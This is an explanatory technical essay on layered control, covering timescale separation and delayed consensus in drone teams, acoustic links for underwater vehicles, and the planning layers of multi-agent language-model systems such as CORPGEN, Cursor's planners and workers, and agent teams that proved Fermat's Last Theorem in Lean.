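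A drone already contains two control loops that depend on this separation. The drone has to tilt to move sideways, so its position controller calculates the required tilt and sends it to the attitude controller as a reference. *Full-Envelope Flight Control for Compound Vertical Takeoff and Landing Aircraft* (2023) states the usual design rule that each loop should converge faster than the loop outside it. According to *Obstacle avoidance-driven controller for safety-critical aerial robots* (2020), position controllers can run at only about 10 Hz, while most attitude controllers run at 250 to 500 Hz. If the position controller stopped, the attitude controller could still keep the drone level, though the drone might drift.

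A controller can make frequent corrections and still settle slowly. One that makes 500 corrections a second may need a second or more to move a heavy aircraft into a new position. For the layer above, the important quantity is how much of its last command is still unfinished when it sends the next one.

Suppose a drone closes the gap to its waypoint with time constant *T*₀, and the next command comes after a time *T*. The fraction of the gap that remains at that moment is

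exp(−*T*/*T*₀)

With *T* = 5*T*₀, 0.7 per cent of the gap remains. If the waypoint was 100 metres away, the drone is within a metre of it, so the upper layer can plan as if it had arrived. With *T* = *T*₀, 37 per cent remains, so the drone is still 37 metres short.

If every command moves the waypoint another 100 metres in the same direction, the drone starts each leg with that distance to cover plus the shortfall from the previous leg. The shortfall just before each new command grows at first but soon levels off.

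| Time between commands | Gap left after a single 100-metre command | Steady shortfall when every command adds 100 metres |
|---|---|---|
| *T*₀ | 37 m | 58 m |
| 2*T*₀ | 14 m | 16 m |
| 3*T*₀ | 5 m | 5 m |
| 5*T*₀ | 0.7 m | 0.7 m |

Separation between layers is a matter of degree. An interval of 3*T*₀ may be long enough for a search over open fields but far too short for flying between trees. The exponential formula is a simplification because it ignores a drone's top speed. A drone with a top speed of 5 metres per second needs at least 20 seconds to cover 100 metres, so an upper layer that commands longer moves has to wait longer between commands.

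Timescale separation is sufficient for good control but not necessary. *A Unified Finite-Time Sliding Mode Quaternion-based Tracking Control for Quadrotor UAVs* (2025) proposes a single design for position and attitude, and proves that the errors disappear in finite time even if the two loops are equally fast. The advantage of separation is modularity. *Full-Envelope Flight Control for Compound Vertical Takeoff and Landing Aircraft* points out that layered control lets engineers use the same modules for different piloting modes.

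### Four conditions

The theory rests on four conditions, which later sections apply to teams of language-model agents:

1. The lower layer settles before the next command arrives.
2. Someone or something measures the lower layer's error, and the error has a known bound.
3. The interface between the layers has a fixed meaning.
4. The fast layer is simple enough to predict.

Even a fast lower layer may not settle if the layer above changes its commands too often. *SplitFlyer* (2020) describes a four-rotor drone that separates into two flying robots, each of which spins rapidly in flight. The flight controller works only if the commanded torque changes slowly compared with the spin, so the designers modified the attitude controller to keep the command from changing too fast.

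Switching between tasks causes a similar problem, for example when a drone stops searching and starts following. *Stability criteria for singularly perturbed impulsive linear switched systems* (2025) extends Tikhonov's approach to systems that switch between modes in this way. The fast part must be stable in every mode, and the reduced system is most informative about the whole when there is a minimum time between switches. Slow messages also leave less time for settling, as the next section explains.

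Error bounds are often missing in practice. Matni and colleagues leave sensor noise and modelling errors out of their main derivation and acknowledge that widely used tracking controllers typically have no guaranteed bound. The planner's margin of 0.05 in the wheeled-robot example is also assumed rather than guaranteed. Where no bound exists, a system can at least measure the error before it moves on, as Kim and colleagues' drone handover did with its seven-second check.

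Physical quantities are the easiest to give a fixed meaning. A velocity of 2 metres per second to the north means the same to a drone as to a four-legged robot. Events are harder, as the ambiguous take-off rule in the ten-drone mission shows. A reference can also be clear but impossible to carry out. The planner's simplified model is valid only if the feedback layer can follow the planned path. A path with turns that are too sharp breaks that assumption, even if the path is unambiguous.

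Predictability is the hardest condition for learned controllers to meet. In the classical design, the fast layer is a short formula whose settling time an engineer can calculate. Matni and colleagues describe a four-legged robot whose full state takes 36 numbers to represent. Researchers fitted a linear model with only ten numbers to data from the robot and used it for planning. The robot kept walking on rough ground and when people pushed it. But the learned part was in the slow layer, and the fast layer remained a conventional controller. Park and colleagues did the reverse in their simulated swarm, where a trained policy chose each drone's movements. Engineers can test how such a policy behaves, but they can't calculate its settling time or worst error from a formula, and the test results may not hold in untested conditions.

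One remedy is to put a safety filter after the component that is hard to predict. The filter lets a command through if it is safe and otherwise makes the smallest change that keeps the machine within its limits. Researchers tried this on a full-size truck. Under its existing cruise control, the truck got too close to the vehicle ahead, which led to a collision. With the filter added, it stayed a safe distance behind. The filter didn't need a model of the cruise control's internal logic, but it did need a formula for the safe distance and a model of how the truck's speed responds to a command.

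## Coordination over rare and delayed messages

Timescale separation gives a lower layer time to carry out a command, but only after the command arrives. A drone's position controller gets its reference almost at once from a program on the same aircraft. A group layer has to communicate by radio, and the links can be very poor. *CC-OPI* (2026) simulates drones that deliver food and medical supplies at 30 to 50 metres per second, with a radio range of 250 metres. On average, a drone had 0.16 other drones in range. A mission produced about 15 contacts between pairs of drones, with a median duration of 12 seconds.

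### Agreeing on a number when messages are late

Suppose five drones have to settle on a common altitude, and each starts with a different value. A simple method is for each drone to keep moving its value towards those of its neighbours, the drones it has a link to:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = Σ (*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the value held by drone *i*, and the sum runs over its neighbours *j*. Each difference has a weight of 1 per second. Two linked drones change each other's values by equal and opposite amounts, so the total of the five values stays constant. If the links connect the whole team, directly or through other drones, all five values converge on the average of the starting values.

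How fast the drones reach agreement depends on the network's Laplacian matrix, which has a row and a column for each drone. Each diagonal entry is the number of links a drone has. Every other entry is −1 if the two drones share a link and 0 if they don't. For five drones in a ring, the first row is 2, −1, 0, 0, −1. The eigenvalues of this matrix are the rates at which different patterns of disagreement die out. One eigenvalue is always zero and corresponds to full agreement. The next smallest is the rate for the slowest pattern, which limits how fast the whole team agrees.

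Now suppose that every value in the rule is *τ* seconds old. Reza Olfati-Saber and Richard Murray analysed this case in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays* (2004). Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, restate the result. The team reaches the average from every starting point if, and only if,

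*τ* < π/(2*λ*)

where *λ* is the largest eigenvalue. At the limit, the fastest pattern of disagreement swings back and forth for ever, and the delay is exactly a quarter of a swing. The correction is then at its strongest just as the disagreement passes through zero, so it pushes the values out on the other side. With a longer delay, the swings grow.

| Links among five drones | Largest eigenvalue | Delay must stay below | Time for the slowest disagreement to shrink to 37 per cent, with no delay |
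|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair (10 links) | 5 | 0.31 s | 0.20 s |
| Ring (5 links) | 3.62 | 0.43 s | 0.72 s |
| Star around one hub (4 links) | 5 | 0.31 s | 1.00 s |

Adding the five missing links to the ring makes the team agree more than three times as fast but lowers the delay it can tolerate. The star tolerates no more delay than the fully linked team and agrees more slowly than the ring. With 100 drones around one hub, the delay limit falls to 16 milliseconds. Olfati-Saber and colleagues advise against building networks with such hubs when the members have to reach agreement.

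A team can tolerate more delay if it corrects more slowly. If all the drones cut their correction rate to a tenth, every eigenvalue shrinks by the same factor. The fully linked team can then tolerate a delay of 3.1 seconds, but it takes ten times as long to agree. If messages were 100 seconds old, the drones would have to correct at less than 1/300 of the rate in the table. A group layer with slow links therefore has to correct slowly, even if its computer is fast.

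The limit applies to a rule in which each drone compares its neighbours' old values with its own equally old value. If it uses its own current value instead, the swings can't grow, because each drone moves towards values that others recently held. But Olfati-Saber and colleagues point out that this version doesn't always preserve the average. That matters if the drones are averaging sensor readings, though hardly at all if they only need to agree on an altitude.

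Real vehicles also have momentum, which makes delay more dangerous. Olfati-Saber and colleagues describe a formation of vehicles with delayed responses. The controller has a comfortable stability margin on a single vehicle but a smaller one in the formation. When vehicle 1 also starts to use its position relative to vehicle 6, the added information makes the formation unstable.

How fast members agree also depends on which of them are linked. In a simulation with 100 members and 300 links, members agreed about 22 times as fast when some links were random and long-range as when all links were between nearest neighbours. The nearest-neighbour network needed 1,000 links to reach a similar speed.

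A team that keeps averaging will agree even if its links don't all exist at the same time, as long as the links that appear during each period together connect everyone. Two drones that never meet can still agree through a third that meets each of them in turn. Pujol-Gonzalez, Cerquides and colleagues (2018) raise the practical objection, in *Decentralized dynamic task allocation for UAVs with limited communication range*, that agreement has no upper time limit and is impossible while the network is split.

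### Sending a message only when something has changed

If drones broadcast their values at fixed intervals, many messages repeat what the receivers already know. In event-triggered communication, a drone broadcasts only when its value has changed enough to matter, and its neighbours use the last value they received until then. Nowzari, Garcia and Cortés (2017), in *Event-Triggered Communication and Control of Networked Systems for Multi-Agent Consensus*, give a rule for deciding what is enough. Write *x̂*ᵢ for the last value that drone *i* broadcast, *n*ᵢ for its number of neighbours, and *σ* for a chosen number between 0 and 1. The drone broadcasts when

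(*x̂*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ)² ≥ (*σ*/4*n*ᵢ) Σ (*x̂*ᵢ − *x̂*ⱼ)²

The left side is the square of the drone's drift since its last message. The right side measures its disagreement with its neighbours. Suppose *σ* is 0.5, the drone last broadcast an altitude of 50 metres, and its two neighbours broadcast 54 and 58. It sends a new message once it has drifted 2.2 metres. If the neighbours had broadcast 50.4 and 50.8, it would send one after drifting 22 centimetres. While the drones are far apart, rough values are enough to move them in the right direction, but they need more precise values as they get closer. The rule uses only values the drones have already broadcast, so checking it requires no extra messages.

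When a drone's last broadcast matches those of its neighbours, the right side is zero and the slightest movement triggers a message. In the worst case, the rule can require infinitely many messages in a finite time. For example, if the gaps between messages were 1 second, then a quarter, then a ninth and so on, all the messages would fall within 1.7 seconds. No radio can do this, and the proof that the drones reach agreement no longer applies.

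The usual remedy is to check the rule at fixed intervals, so that two messages are always at least one interval apart. In one version that Nowzari and colleagues describe, the interval may be at most 1/(2*λ*), where *λ* is again the largest eigenvalue of the Laplacian. This limit is 0.1 seconds for the five fully linked drones and 0.14 seconds for the ring.

Engineers still use this kind of rule. *SyncSBC* (2026), a control system for robot swarms, has each robot transmit only when its drift exceeds a set multiple of its disagreement with its neighbours. A related approach calculates in advance when the next message will be needed. In a case study in *UAV Control and Communication Enabled Low-Altitude Economy* (2026), a base station steers a drone by radio and varies the time between updates. This method used 51.8 per cent less communication energy than a conventional predictive controller.

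Drones can send even less data by choosing what to share. *Managing Context and Communication in Distributed Agentic UAV Swarms* (2026) describes ten drones that search for moving survivors, each running its own small language model. Selective sharing reduced the data they sent from 6 or 7 megabytes per mission to less than half a megabyte. The drones also counted the survivors more accurately than the best language-model system in the comparison.

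Under event-triggered rules, a drone that receives no message treats its neighbour's value as nearly unchanged. If the neighbour did broadcast and the message was lost, that value is out of date, and neither drone can detect the error. The sender now measures its drift from a value that the receiver never got. With regular broadcasts, the next message would correct the error, but an event-triggered message may not come for a long time. Event triggering is therefore most useful when the radio channel is crowded but reliable. On a link that loses messages, it needs acknowledgements or an occasional repeat.

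### Dividing tasks without a central planner

Drones can agree on an altitude by averaging, but they need another method to decide which drone inspects which site. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which assigns tasks by combining an auction with an agreement rule and needs no auctioneer. A bundle is the set of tasks that one drone plans to carry out.

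The algorithm alternates between two phases:

1. In the auction phase, each drone adds tasks to its bundle one at a time, up to a fixed limit. Its bid for a task is the amount by which its total score would rise if it inserted the task at the best point in its route.
2. In the consensus phase, neighbours exchange lists of the highest bids and the winners they know of, with timestamps. For each task, a drone adopts its neighbour's entry if another drone has outbid the winner on its own list. It clears its entry if the information is unclear, and keeps it if its own information is at least as recent.

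A drone that loses a task also has to drop every task it added later. Suppose drone A plans to visit site 1 and then site 2. It bids 90 for site 1 but only 60 for site 2, because it will get there late. Drone B bids 95 for site 1 and wins it. A could now fly straight to site 2 and bid 80. If the old bid of 60 stood, B could take site 2 with a bid of 70, even though A would do the job better. So A drops both tasks and bids again.

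*Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (Sao, Ho and colleagues, 2025) restates the guarantee that the drones reach a conflict-free assignment after at most *N* × *D* rounds. *N* is the number of tasks they can take on, and *D* is the network's diameter, the largest number of links a message must cross between two drones. With five drones and ten tasks, the limit is 10 rounds if every pair has a link and 20 if the drones are linked in a ring. At one round per second, either would be fast enough. At one round every 100 seconds, the average interval between tactical messages in the ten-drone flight, the ring could need more than half an hour.

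The total score is at least half of the best possible, provided the drones have accurate information about the situation. The proof also requires that a task never becomes more valuable because a drone has taken on another one. This excludes, for example, a stop at a charging station that makes a distant inspection possible. The network also has to stay connected and unchanged, and the drones have to work synchronously. In *CC-OPI*'s missions, the network usually starts with no links.

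Choi and colleagues found that the algorithm still produces assignments without conflicts when the drones have inconsistent information or the network varies, but Pujol-Gonzalez and colleagues consider it poorly suited to frequent disconnections. The two views are compatible, because bids can still eventually reach every drone on a changing network but not on one that is split. If a team splits in two, each half can settle on an assignment with no internal conflicts, while both send a drone to the same site. Neither half can detect the duplication until they reconnect.

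Lost messages delay agreement even when the network stays connected. Sao and colleagues tried to reduce losses by sending fewer messages. In their version, a drone broadcasts only if its list of bids or winners has changed since the last round. In simulations of 5 to 50 drones, with 100 runs for each setting, this version reached assignments of the same quality with up to 52 per cent fewer broadcasts when each drone could take one task, and up to 40 per cent fewer when it could take four or more. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) tested a similar variant with 20 robots and 100 victims to rescue. The variant was among the most effective methods and sent the fewest messages.

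Neither test included lost messages. Sao and colleagues argue that repeating old information would not change what the neighbours know, but this holds only if the information arrived the first time. The original algorithm sends the full lists every round, so a later round can make up for a lost message. The event-driven version removes that repetition. Until someone tests it with realistic losses, the savings can be claimed only for reliable links.

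Pujol-Gonzalez and colleagues have drones coordinate only with others in radio range, so the whole team never has to agree. In their example, park rangers ask drones to check places in a park much larger than the drones' radio range. A ranger gives each request to one drone. That drone owns the request until it reaches the place or hands the request to another drone. Drones that come into range of one another exchange their positions and requests, spend a fixed number of rounds working out a better division of the requests, and transfer ownership. Then they start again with fresh information.

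This method can't find the best plan for the whole park, because no drone knows about every request. But a quick decision based on local information may be better than a careful one that is out of date when it arrives. In simulations, the version that accounted for each drone's workload cut the average time to serve a request by 6 to 16 per cent compared with other decentralised methods. In the best case, it matched central planning. A weakness of single ownership is that if a drone crashes, no other drone is responsible for its requests.

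### Underwater vehicles built around slow links

Radio hardly travels through seawater, so underwater vehicles communicate by sound. *Nested Autonomy for Unmanned Marine Vehicles with MOOS-IvP* (Benjamin, Schmidt and colleagues, 2010) describes a system designed around this limit. It covers areas of more than 100 square kilometres for days or weeks. The system divides decisions among three levels, according to how quickly information can reach each one.

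| Level | What it decides | Communication |
|---|---|---|
| On board | Heading, speed and depth, and how to react to sudden events, such as a whale to follow | 100 megabytes per second, almost no delay |
| Cluster of vehicles | How to combine the vehicles' observations and coordinate their movements | 100 bytes per minute by acoustic modem, with interruptions |
| Human operator | Where to deploy the vehicles, given forecasts and shipping | Delays of 10 to 30 minutes |

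A vehicle's internal network carries 60 million times as much data as its acoustic link. The onboard software chooses a heading, speed and depth one to four times a second, and the manufacturer's separate controller carries out those choices. The operator can adjust the deployment hourly at best, and sometimes only daily. Benjamin and colleagues call these decisions "tactical", although they correspond to the strategic layer of a drone team. An operator who expects an ocean current to shift can still send vehicles ahead to meet it, but can't steer a vehicle that is following a whale.

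Schneider and Schmidt (2010), in *Unified Command and Control for Heterogeneous Marine Sensing Networks*, report that the links carried between 20 and 2,000 bits per second in good conditions during sea trials in 2008 and 2009. The links sometimes failed for tens of minutes in water about 20 metres deep. Messages therefore had to be tiny. A full command to an underwater vehicle had 22 fields but fitted into 31 bytes, which take about 12 seconds to send at the lowest speed and an eighth of a second at the highest.

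The compression works because sender and receiver hold the same file, which gives the meaning and range of every field, so the message contains only the values. The shared file meets the condition of a fixed interface from the previous section, but vehicles with different files may misread each other. During one trial, two vehicles had to circle a possible mine while keeping a constant angle between them. The team added a few fields to the regular status message, which let the vehicles coordinate the manoeuvre under water.

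With so little capacity, the choice of what to send first matters a great deal. Schneider and Schmidt give each type of message a priority that rises over time:

*P* = *V* (*t* − *t*₀)/*L*

Here *V* is the importance of the message type, *t* − *t*₀ is the time since the vehicle last sent a message of that type, and *L* is how long such a message stays useful. At each opportunity, the vehicle sends the type with the highest priority. Suppose contact reports have *V* = 10 and *L* = 60 seconds, status reports have *V* = 2 and *L* = 120 seconds, and the vehicle can send every 15 seconds. A contact report's priority reaches 2.5 in the 15 seconds between opportunities, while a status report's takes 150 seconds to reach the same value. The operator mostly gets contact reports, but still gets a status report every two or three minutes indicating that the vehicle is working properly.

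Vehicles can also move to improve a link. In water, sound travels more reliably up and down than sideways, so Schneider and Schmidt had two robotic kayaks follow about 100 metres behind an underwater vehicle. The kayaks received its acoustic messages and relayed them to the ship by wi-fi.

### What to send when messages are old

A position report can be wrong by up to the object's speed multiplied by the message's age. After 100 seconds, a car driving at 10 metres per second can be a kilometre from its reported position, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about three square kilometres. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second can move at most 150 metres in the same time. If a drone's camera can find a target within 50 metres of its expected position, the car's report stays usable for 5 seconds and the walker's for 33.

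Sending the velocity as well helps a little, since the receiver can estimate how far the car has driven. But the estimate assumes that the car keeps the same speed and direction. If it turned round just after the report, it could be two kilometres from the estimated position after 100 seconds.

An instruction to search a certain area doesn't age in this way, because the area stays where it is and the drone searches it using its own current observations. Higher layers have slow links, so they should send assignments like this one, or goals and rules, and leave fast-changing quantities to the layers that can measure them. Pujol-Gonzalez and colleagues cite a system in which drones agree on which section of a wildfire's edge each will watch. When conditions change, every drone keeps watching its old section until the team has agreed on new ones. This works fairly well even if agreement takes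 a long time, because the edge of a fire usually moves slowly.

Assignments go out of date suddenly. A search assignment stays valid until another drone searches the area or the operator cancels the search, and then it is useless. How long an assignment can safely stand without confirmation depends on how likely such an event is. It may be hours in a quiet search, but much less if the target could be found at any minute.

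Every message in Benjamin and colleagues' onboard system records when the data were written and which program wrote them, so a receiver can take the data's age into account and keep the newer of two conflicting reports. Schneider and Schmidt found that on very bad links, it was best to deliver the newest message and not insist on delivering all of them. That suits position reports, since a new one replaces the old. But two commands may both matter, so the receiving modem acknowledges each underwater command and the operator sees the acknowledgement.

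### When the link falls silent

A vehicle first has to work out whether the link has failed. Suppose a receiver gets one message in three, as happened with the take-off message in the ten-drone flight, and each loss is independent of the others. It will then miss three regular messages in a row about 30 per cent of the time, even though the link still works. To reduce the chance of a false alarm below 1 per cent, it has to wait until it has missed 12 in a row, which takes 20 minutes at one message every 100 seconds. A vehicle on a poor link therefore needs a sensible way to behave long before it can be sure that it has lost contact.

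When no new order arrives, the simplest choice is to carry on with the last one. Park and colleagues' simulated drones keep their last valid destinations, and Bychkov's groups would keep their last strategy. How long this remains sensible depends on the information behind the order. A drone searching a fixed area can continue until it has finished, but one flying to a car's reported position should switch to searching the surroundings once the report is more than a few seconds old. Collision avoidance should never depend on a message from a slower layer, so it has to run on board. An order may also carry an expiry time, which matters more when the order grants authority, as a later section explains.

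Vehicles also need a plan for when they have finished their orders. In the park example, a drone serves all the requests it owns, then flies back towards the nearest operator until it is in radio range and can receive more. On the way, it may meet a drone coming from the operator with a new request. If the returning drone is closer to the site, it takes over the request and turns round, and the other goes back for the next one. The drones can carry requests much farther than their radios reach this way, without a planned relay.

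## How teams of language-model agents are layered, and with what results

Language-model agents usually have much better communication links than drones do. Agents in the same data centre can read a shared database in a fraction of a second, and few messages get lost. Developers still have to decide which agents plan, which carry out the plans and how each learns what the others have done. In 2026 Microsoft, the programming-tool company Cursor and Anthropic each described a system that separates planning from execution, in quite different ways.

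### An office worker with three planning horizons

*CORPGEN* (Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that simulates office employees. Each employee is a language-model agent with a job, working hours and the usual office programs. At the start of a month, the agent sets objectives with milestones. A researcher might plan findings by week two, a draft by week three and a presentation by the end of the month. Each day the agent turns the objectives into a list of 6 to 12 tasks with priorities and dependencies. It then works in cycles, each time picking a task from the list and using its tools to carry it out.

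Jaye and colleagues call these levels strategic, tactical and operational, but all three sit inside one agent, as they do in 3T. The tactical level divides up that agent's day rather than a group's work. The levels communicate through the agent's memory, which holds plans and summaries of past actions. At the start of each cycle, the system copies the few most relevant entries into the agent's context. Subagents with their own contexts do web research and operate the desktop programs. They return only a structured result, so the details of one task are less likely to get mixed up with those of another.

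The timescales are far apart only when cycles are short. Cycles start at least five minutes apart, so up to 120 fit into a ten-hour working day. But every cycle runs to completion, and operating a desktop program can take hours. If a cycle lasts three hours, only three fit into the day, and the daily plan is hardly slower than the actions it should guide. The agent also revises its plans whenever they stop matching the situation. A blocked task can change the day's priorities and, if necessary, the month's objectives. After three failed attempts at a task, the agent skips it.

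Jaye and colleagues tested CORPGEN on 46 office tasks, with GPT-5.1 as the language model and a six-hour limit. They ran three programs that operate a computer, first on their own and then under CORPGEN's planner. With about 12 tasks in a session, the planner made no difference. With all 46, it raised the share of tasks completed from 4.3 to 8.7 per cent for the first program, from 8.7 to 16.3 per cent for the second, and from 14.1 to 17.4 per cent for the third. Most tasks still failed, but the planner reduced the harm from the heavier workload.

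In a second test, Jaye and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time to UFO2, the weakest of the three programs. UFO2 alone completed two of the 46 tasks. With a planning layer and context management it completed four, and extra tools for planning and tracking tasks left the total at four. Adding "experiential learning" raised it to seven. This component, which has little to do with layers, saves a cleaned-up record of the steps when a task succeeds and later shows the agent the records that most resemble its current task. Three of the five additional tasks therefore came with better execution at the operational level. The researchers also found that sending these lessons straight to the program operating the computer worked better than routing them through the planner.

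With numbers this small, chance would produce a gap as wide as two against seven about one time in six, even if both versions were equally good and the tasks independent. In the earlier workload test, the full system with UFO2 completed only four tasks.

All the tests also took place within a single simulated day, so they can't show whether monthly objectives keep an agent on course. In such short sessions, one planning tool made a separate daily plan unnecessary. Several simulated employees can work together by email and chat, but Jaye and colleagues leave evaluating this to future work. The results support giving an overloaded agent some kind of planner, but provide almost no evidence that planning on three timescales is necessary.

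A side experiment is relevant to measuring a lower layer's error. A language model judging an agent's success agreed with human judges about 90 per cent of the time when it looked at the finished files, but about 40 per cent of the time when it looked at a record of the agent's actions.

### From equal agents to planners and workers

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes how Cursor arrived at its layers by trial and error. At first all agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file. To claim a task, an agent had to lock the file so that no other agent could change it. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three.

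A lock limits how much work a team can do because only one agent can hold it at a time. If each agent needs the lock for 40 per cent of the time a task takes, the team can't do more than two and a half agents' worth of work, however many agents it has. Cursor's agents often held the lock too long or forgot to release it. Some crashed while holding it, and others changed the file without it.

Cursor then removed the locks and let every agent read the file freely. An agent's change failed if the file had changed since that agent last read it, so an agent working from old information couldn't overwrite new information. This was more robust than locking, but agents still chose small, safe changes and avoided hard tasks, and none took responsibility for getting a whole feature to work.

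The third design has planners and workers. Planners explore the code and create tasks, and they can start sub-planners for particular areas. Each worker takes one task, completes it and adds its changes to the shared code without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether to continue, and the next cycle starts afresh. The planners form the tactical layer and the workers form the operational one. People choose the project, so the judge's decision is the closest any agent comes to a strategic one.

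Cursor used this design to build a web browser from scratch. Hundreds of workers ran at once for nearly a week and wrote over a million lines of code, with few conflicts between their changes. In another project, agents spent more than three weeks moving Cursor's own code from one user-interface framework to another. The result passed the automated tests but still needed careful review.

Cursor also tried an integrator, an agent that checked quality and resolved conflicts between changes, but dropped it because it created more bottlenecks than it removed. If 100 workers each submitted one change every half hour, a single integrator would have 18 seconds for each change. The workers could resolve conflicts themselves.

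Feedback to the planners is still weak. Lin writes that planners should wake up when their tasks are finished but don't yet, and that some agents run far too long. Cursor has to restart the agents periodically because they drift from the goal. In control terms, the upper layer often gets no signal of whether the lower layer has settled.

Lin's report from practice includes no trial that changed only the hierarchy. Lin says prompts mattered more than either the model or the software around it, so better prompts may explain part of the improvement. The number of lines is also a poor measure of the code's quality. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project with a clearer and more objective test, whether a compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system. Sixteen agents worked on one codebase over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000,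 and wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can do so for three kinds of processor.

### Two computer-checked proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete proof that a computer can check, which dozens of agents wrote over 11 days in August.

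In earlier, failed attempts, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform for writing proofs in Lean. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind Prove2Me, describes the platform's key idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent that can't prove a statement directly splits it into smaller ones, and any agent can ask the platform which unproved statements are ready to work on. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) attributes the earlier failures to agents losing track of which results depended on which and duplicating one another's work.

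In this run, much of the tactical layer was a data structure, the tree that agents used to decide what to prove next. A researcher occasionally suggested priorities, such as finishing a particular theorem soon. Each statement and its proof had separate files, so agents could work at the same time without editing the same text.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, shows how the agents used the tree. Agents usually checked that a statement was true as written before others tried to prove it, which caught several false statements early. Information about finished work spread within minutes. When the platform marked a major theorem as proved at 9:40 one evening, three agents noted it at 9:43.

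The agents were much worse at predicting how long their work would take. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of that theorem, and they finished it the same evening. On the fourth day, one agent had estimated that a lemma would take a few days. Another pointed out that the lemma's proof needed a result listed in the project as months of work, yet the agents finished the entire project a week later. A planner that relies on such estimates can't tell how long to wait before deciding again.

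In November, Martin reported a second run, this time without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. It used one lead and 999 helpers.

| | September proof | November proof |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Internal model comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
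| Length of proof | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |
| Coordination | Prove2Me's tree of statements | A lead, a shared database and a code repository |
| Human direction during the run | Occasional priorities | None |

The second team was about nine times as fast, but the hierarchy can't explain the whole difference. The second team also had a newer model, many more agents, and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. It was given a list of 60 statements as well, made up of the theorem itself and 59 milestones on the way to it. A good list of milestones is a large part of the plan, and the agents in the first run had to work out the intermediate statements themselves.

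The token counts suggest that many helpers were often waiting. In November, each agent produced about 2 million tokens on average, or 70,000 an hour. If 50 agents worked throughout the September run, each produced about 450,000 an hour. This comparison is rough, since Anthropic says only that the first team had "dozens" of agents, but the November agents seem to have spent much less of their time writing. They may have been waiting for Lean to check proofs or for a suitable statement to work on.

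The lead can't have managed the helpers one by one. At one minute per assignment, it would need more than 16 hours to give each helper a single task. It didn't have to, because agents could claim tasks from the database themselves. The database could also accept changes from 1,000 agents at once without letting them corrupt one another's entries, the problem that Cursor's locks had failed to solve. Computing power was a tighter limit than messages. When all the agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart, so each agent in the final run had its own machine.

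### The layers side by side

| | Ten-drone team | CORPGEN | Cursor | November Fermat team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic layer | Rules for starting other groups, loaded before take-off | Monthly objectives | People choose the project, and a judge decides after each cycle whether to go on | 60 statements, fixed before the run |
| Tactical layer | Rules for coordinating a group, also loaded before take-off | Daily list of 6 to 12 tasks | Planners and sub-planners create tasks | A lead splits and assigns the work |
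| Operational layer | Each drone chooses its next movement | The agent acts on one task per cycle | Workers each complete one task | Helpers write proofs and test them |
| Timescale | Object lists 5 times a second; group messages about every 100 seconds | Month, day, and cycles at least 5 minutes apart | Workers run until their task is done | No fixed rates; 28.7 hours in all |
| Channel | Radio | The agent's own memory | Shared code repository | Database and code repository |

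Of the three agent systems, only CORPGEN runs each layer on its own schedule. In the other two, a planner takes a step about as quickly as a worker, but the planner's decisions last longer because it assigns larger pieces of work.

The November team most resembles the ten-drone team at the strategic level. People or an offline program set both teams' overall plans in advance, and nobody had to revise the goals during the mission. The tactical layers differ more, because the lead could write new assignments during the work.

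### Single agents and teams on the same budget

Cursor and Anthropic changed several things at once between their early and later systems. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the effect of a team's structure. They are a different group from the one behind the drone handover. In the 2026 revision of the study, they compared 260 configurations, each combining one of nine language models, one of five structures and one of six sets of tasks. One model was unavailable for two of the sets.

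The five structures were:

- a single agent
- an independent team, whose members never communicate and whose answers the system simply joins together
- a centralised team, in which an orchestrator assigns work and combines the results
- a decentralised team, whose members debate with one another
- a hybrid team, with an orchestrator and some direct contact between members.

Single agents and teams had the same tools, instructions and limit on total steps, so a single agent got more steps than each member of a team. The teams had at most four agents.

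Centralised teams doing financial analysis improved most over a single agent, with a success rate of 63.1 per cent compared with 34.9 per cent, a relative gain of 80.8 per cent. The largest drop was for independent teams crafting objects in the game Minecraft, which succeeded 17.0 per cent of the time compared with 56.8 per cent for a single agent, a relative fall of 70.0 per cent.

| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Independent team, relative change | Centralised team, relative change |
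|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Centralised teams did better than independent ones on five of the six sets. The exception was command-line work, where each model attempted only 20 tasks, so chance could explain the difference. But centralised teams were clearly better than a single agent only in financial analysis. A developer who has already decided to use several agents has good reason to connect them, but one agent would often have been better.

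Agents can be connected without a hierarchy. Decentralised teams beat centralised ones at web research, office work and crafting, and came close in financial analysis. Independent teams are also a weak baseline, because their design includes no step for comparing the members' answers or voting on them.

Two examples show where the gains and losses came from. To craft a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team split these steps among three agents, although the first two steps didn't need separate agents. In financial analysis, separate agents could study the news, the company's official filings and its operations, and the orchestrator then combined findings that a single agent would have had to collect one after another.

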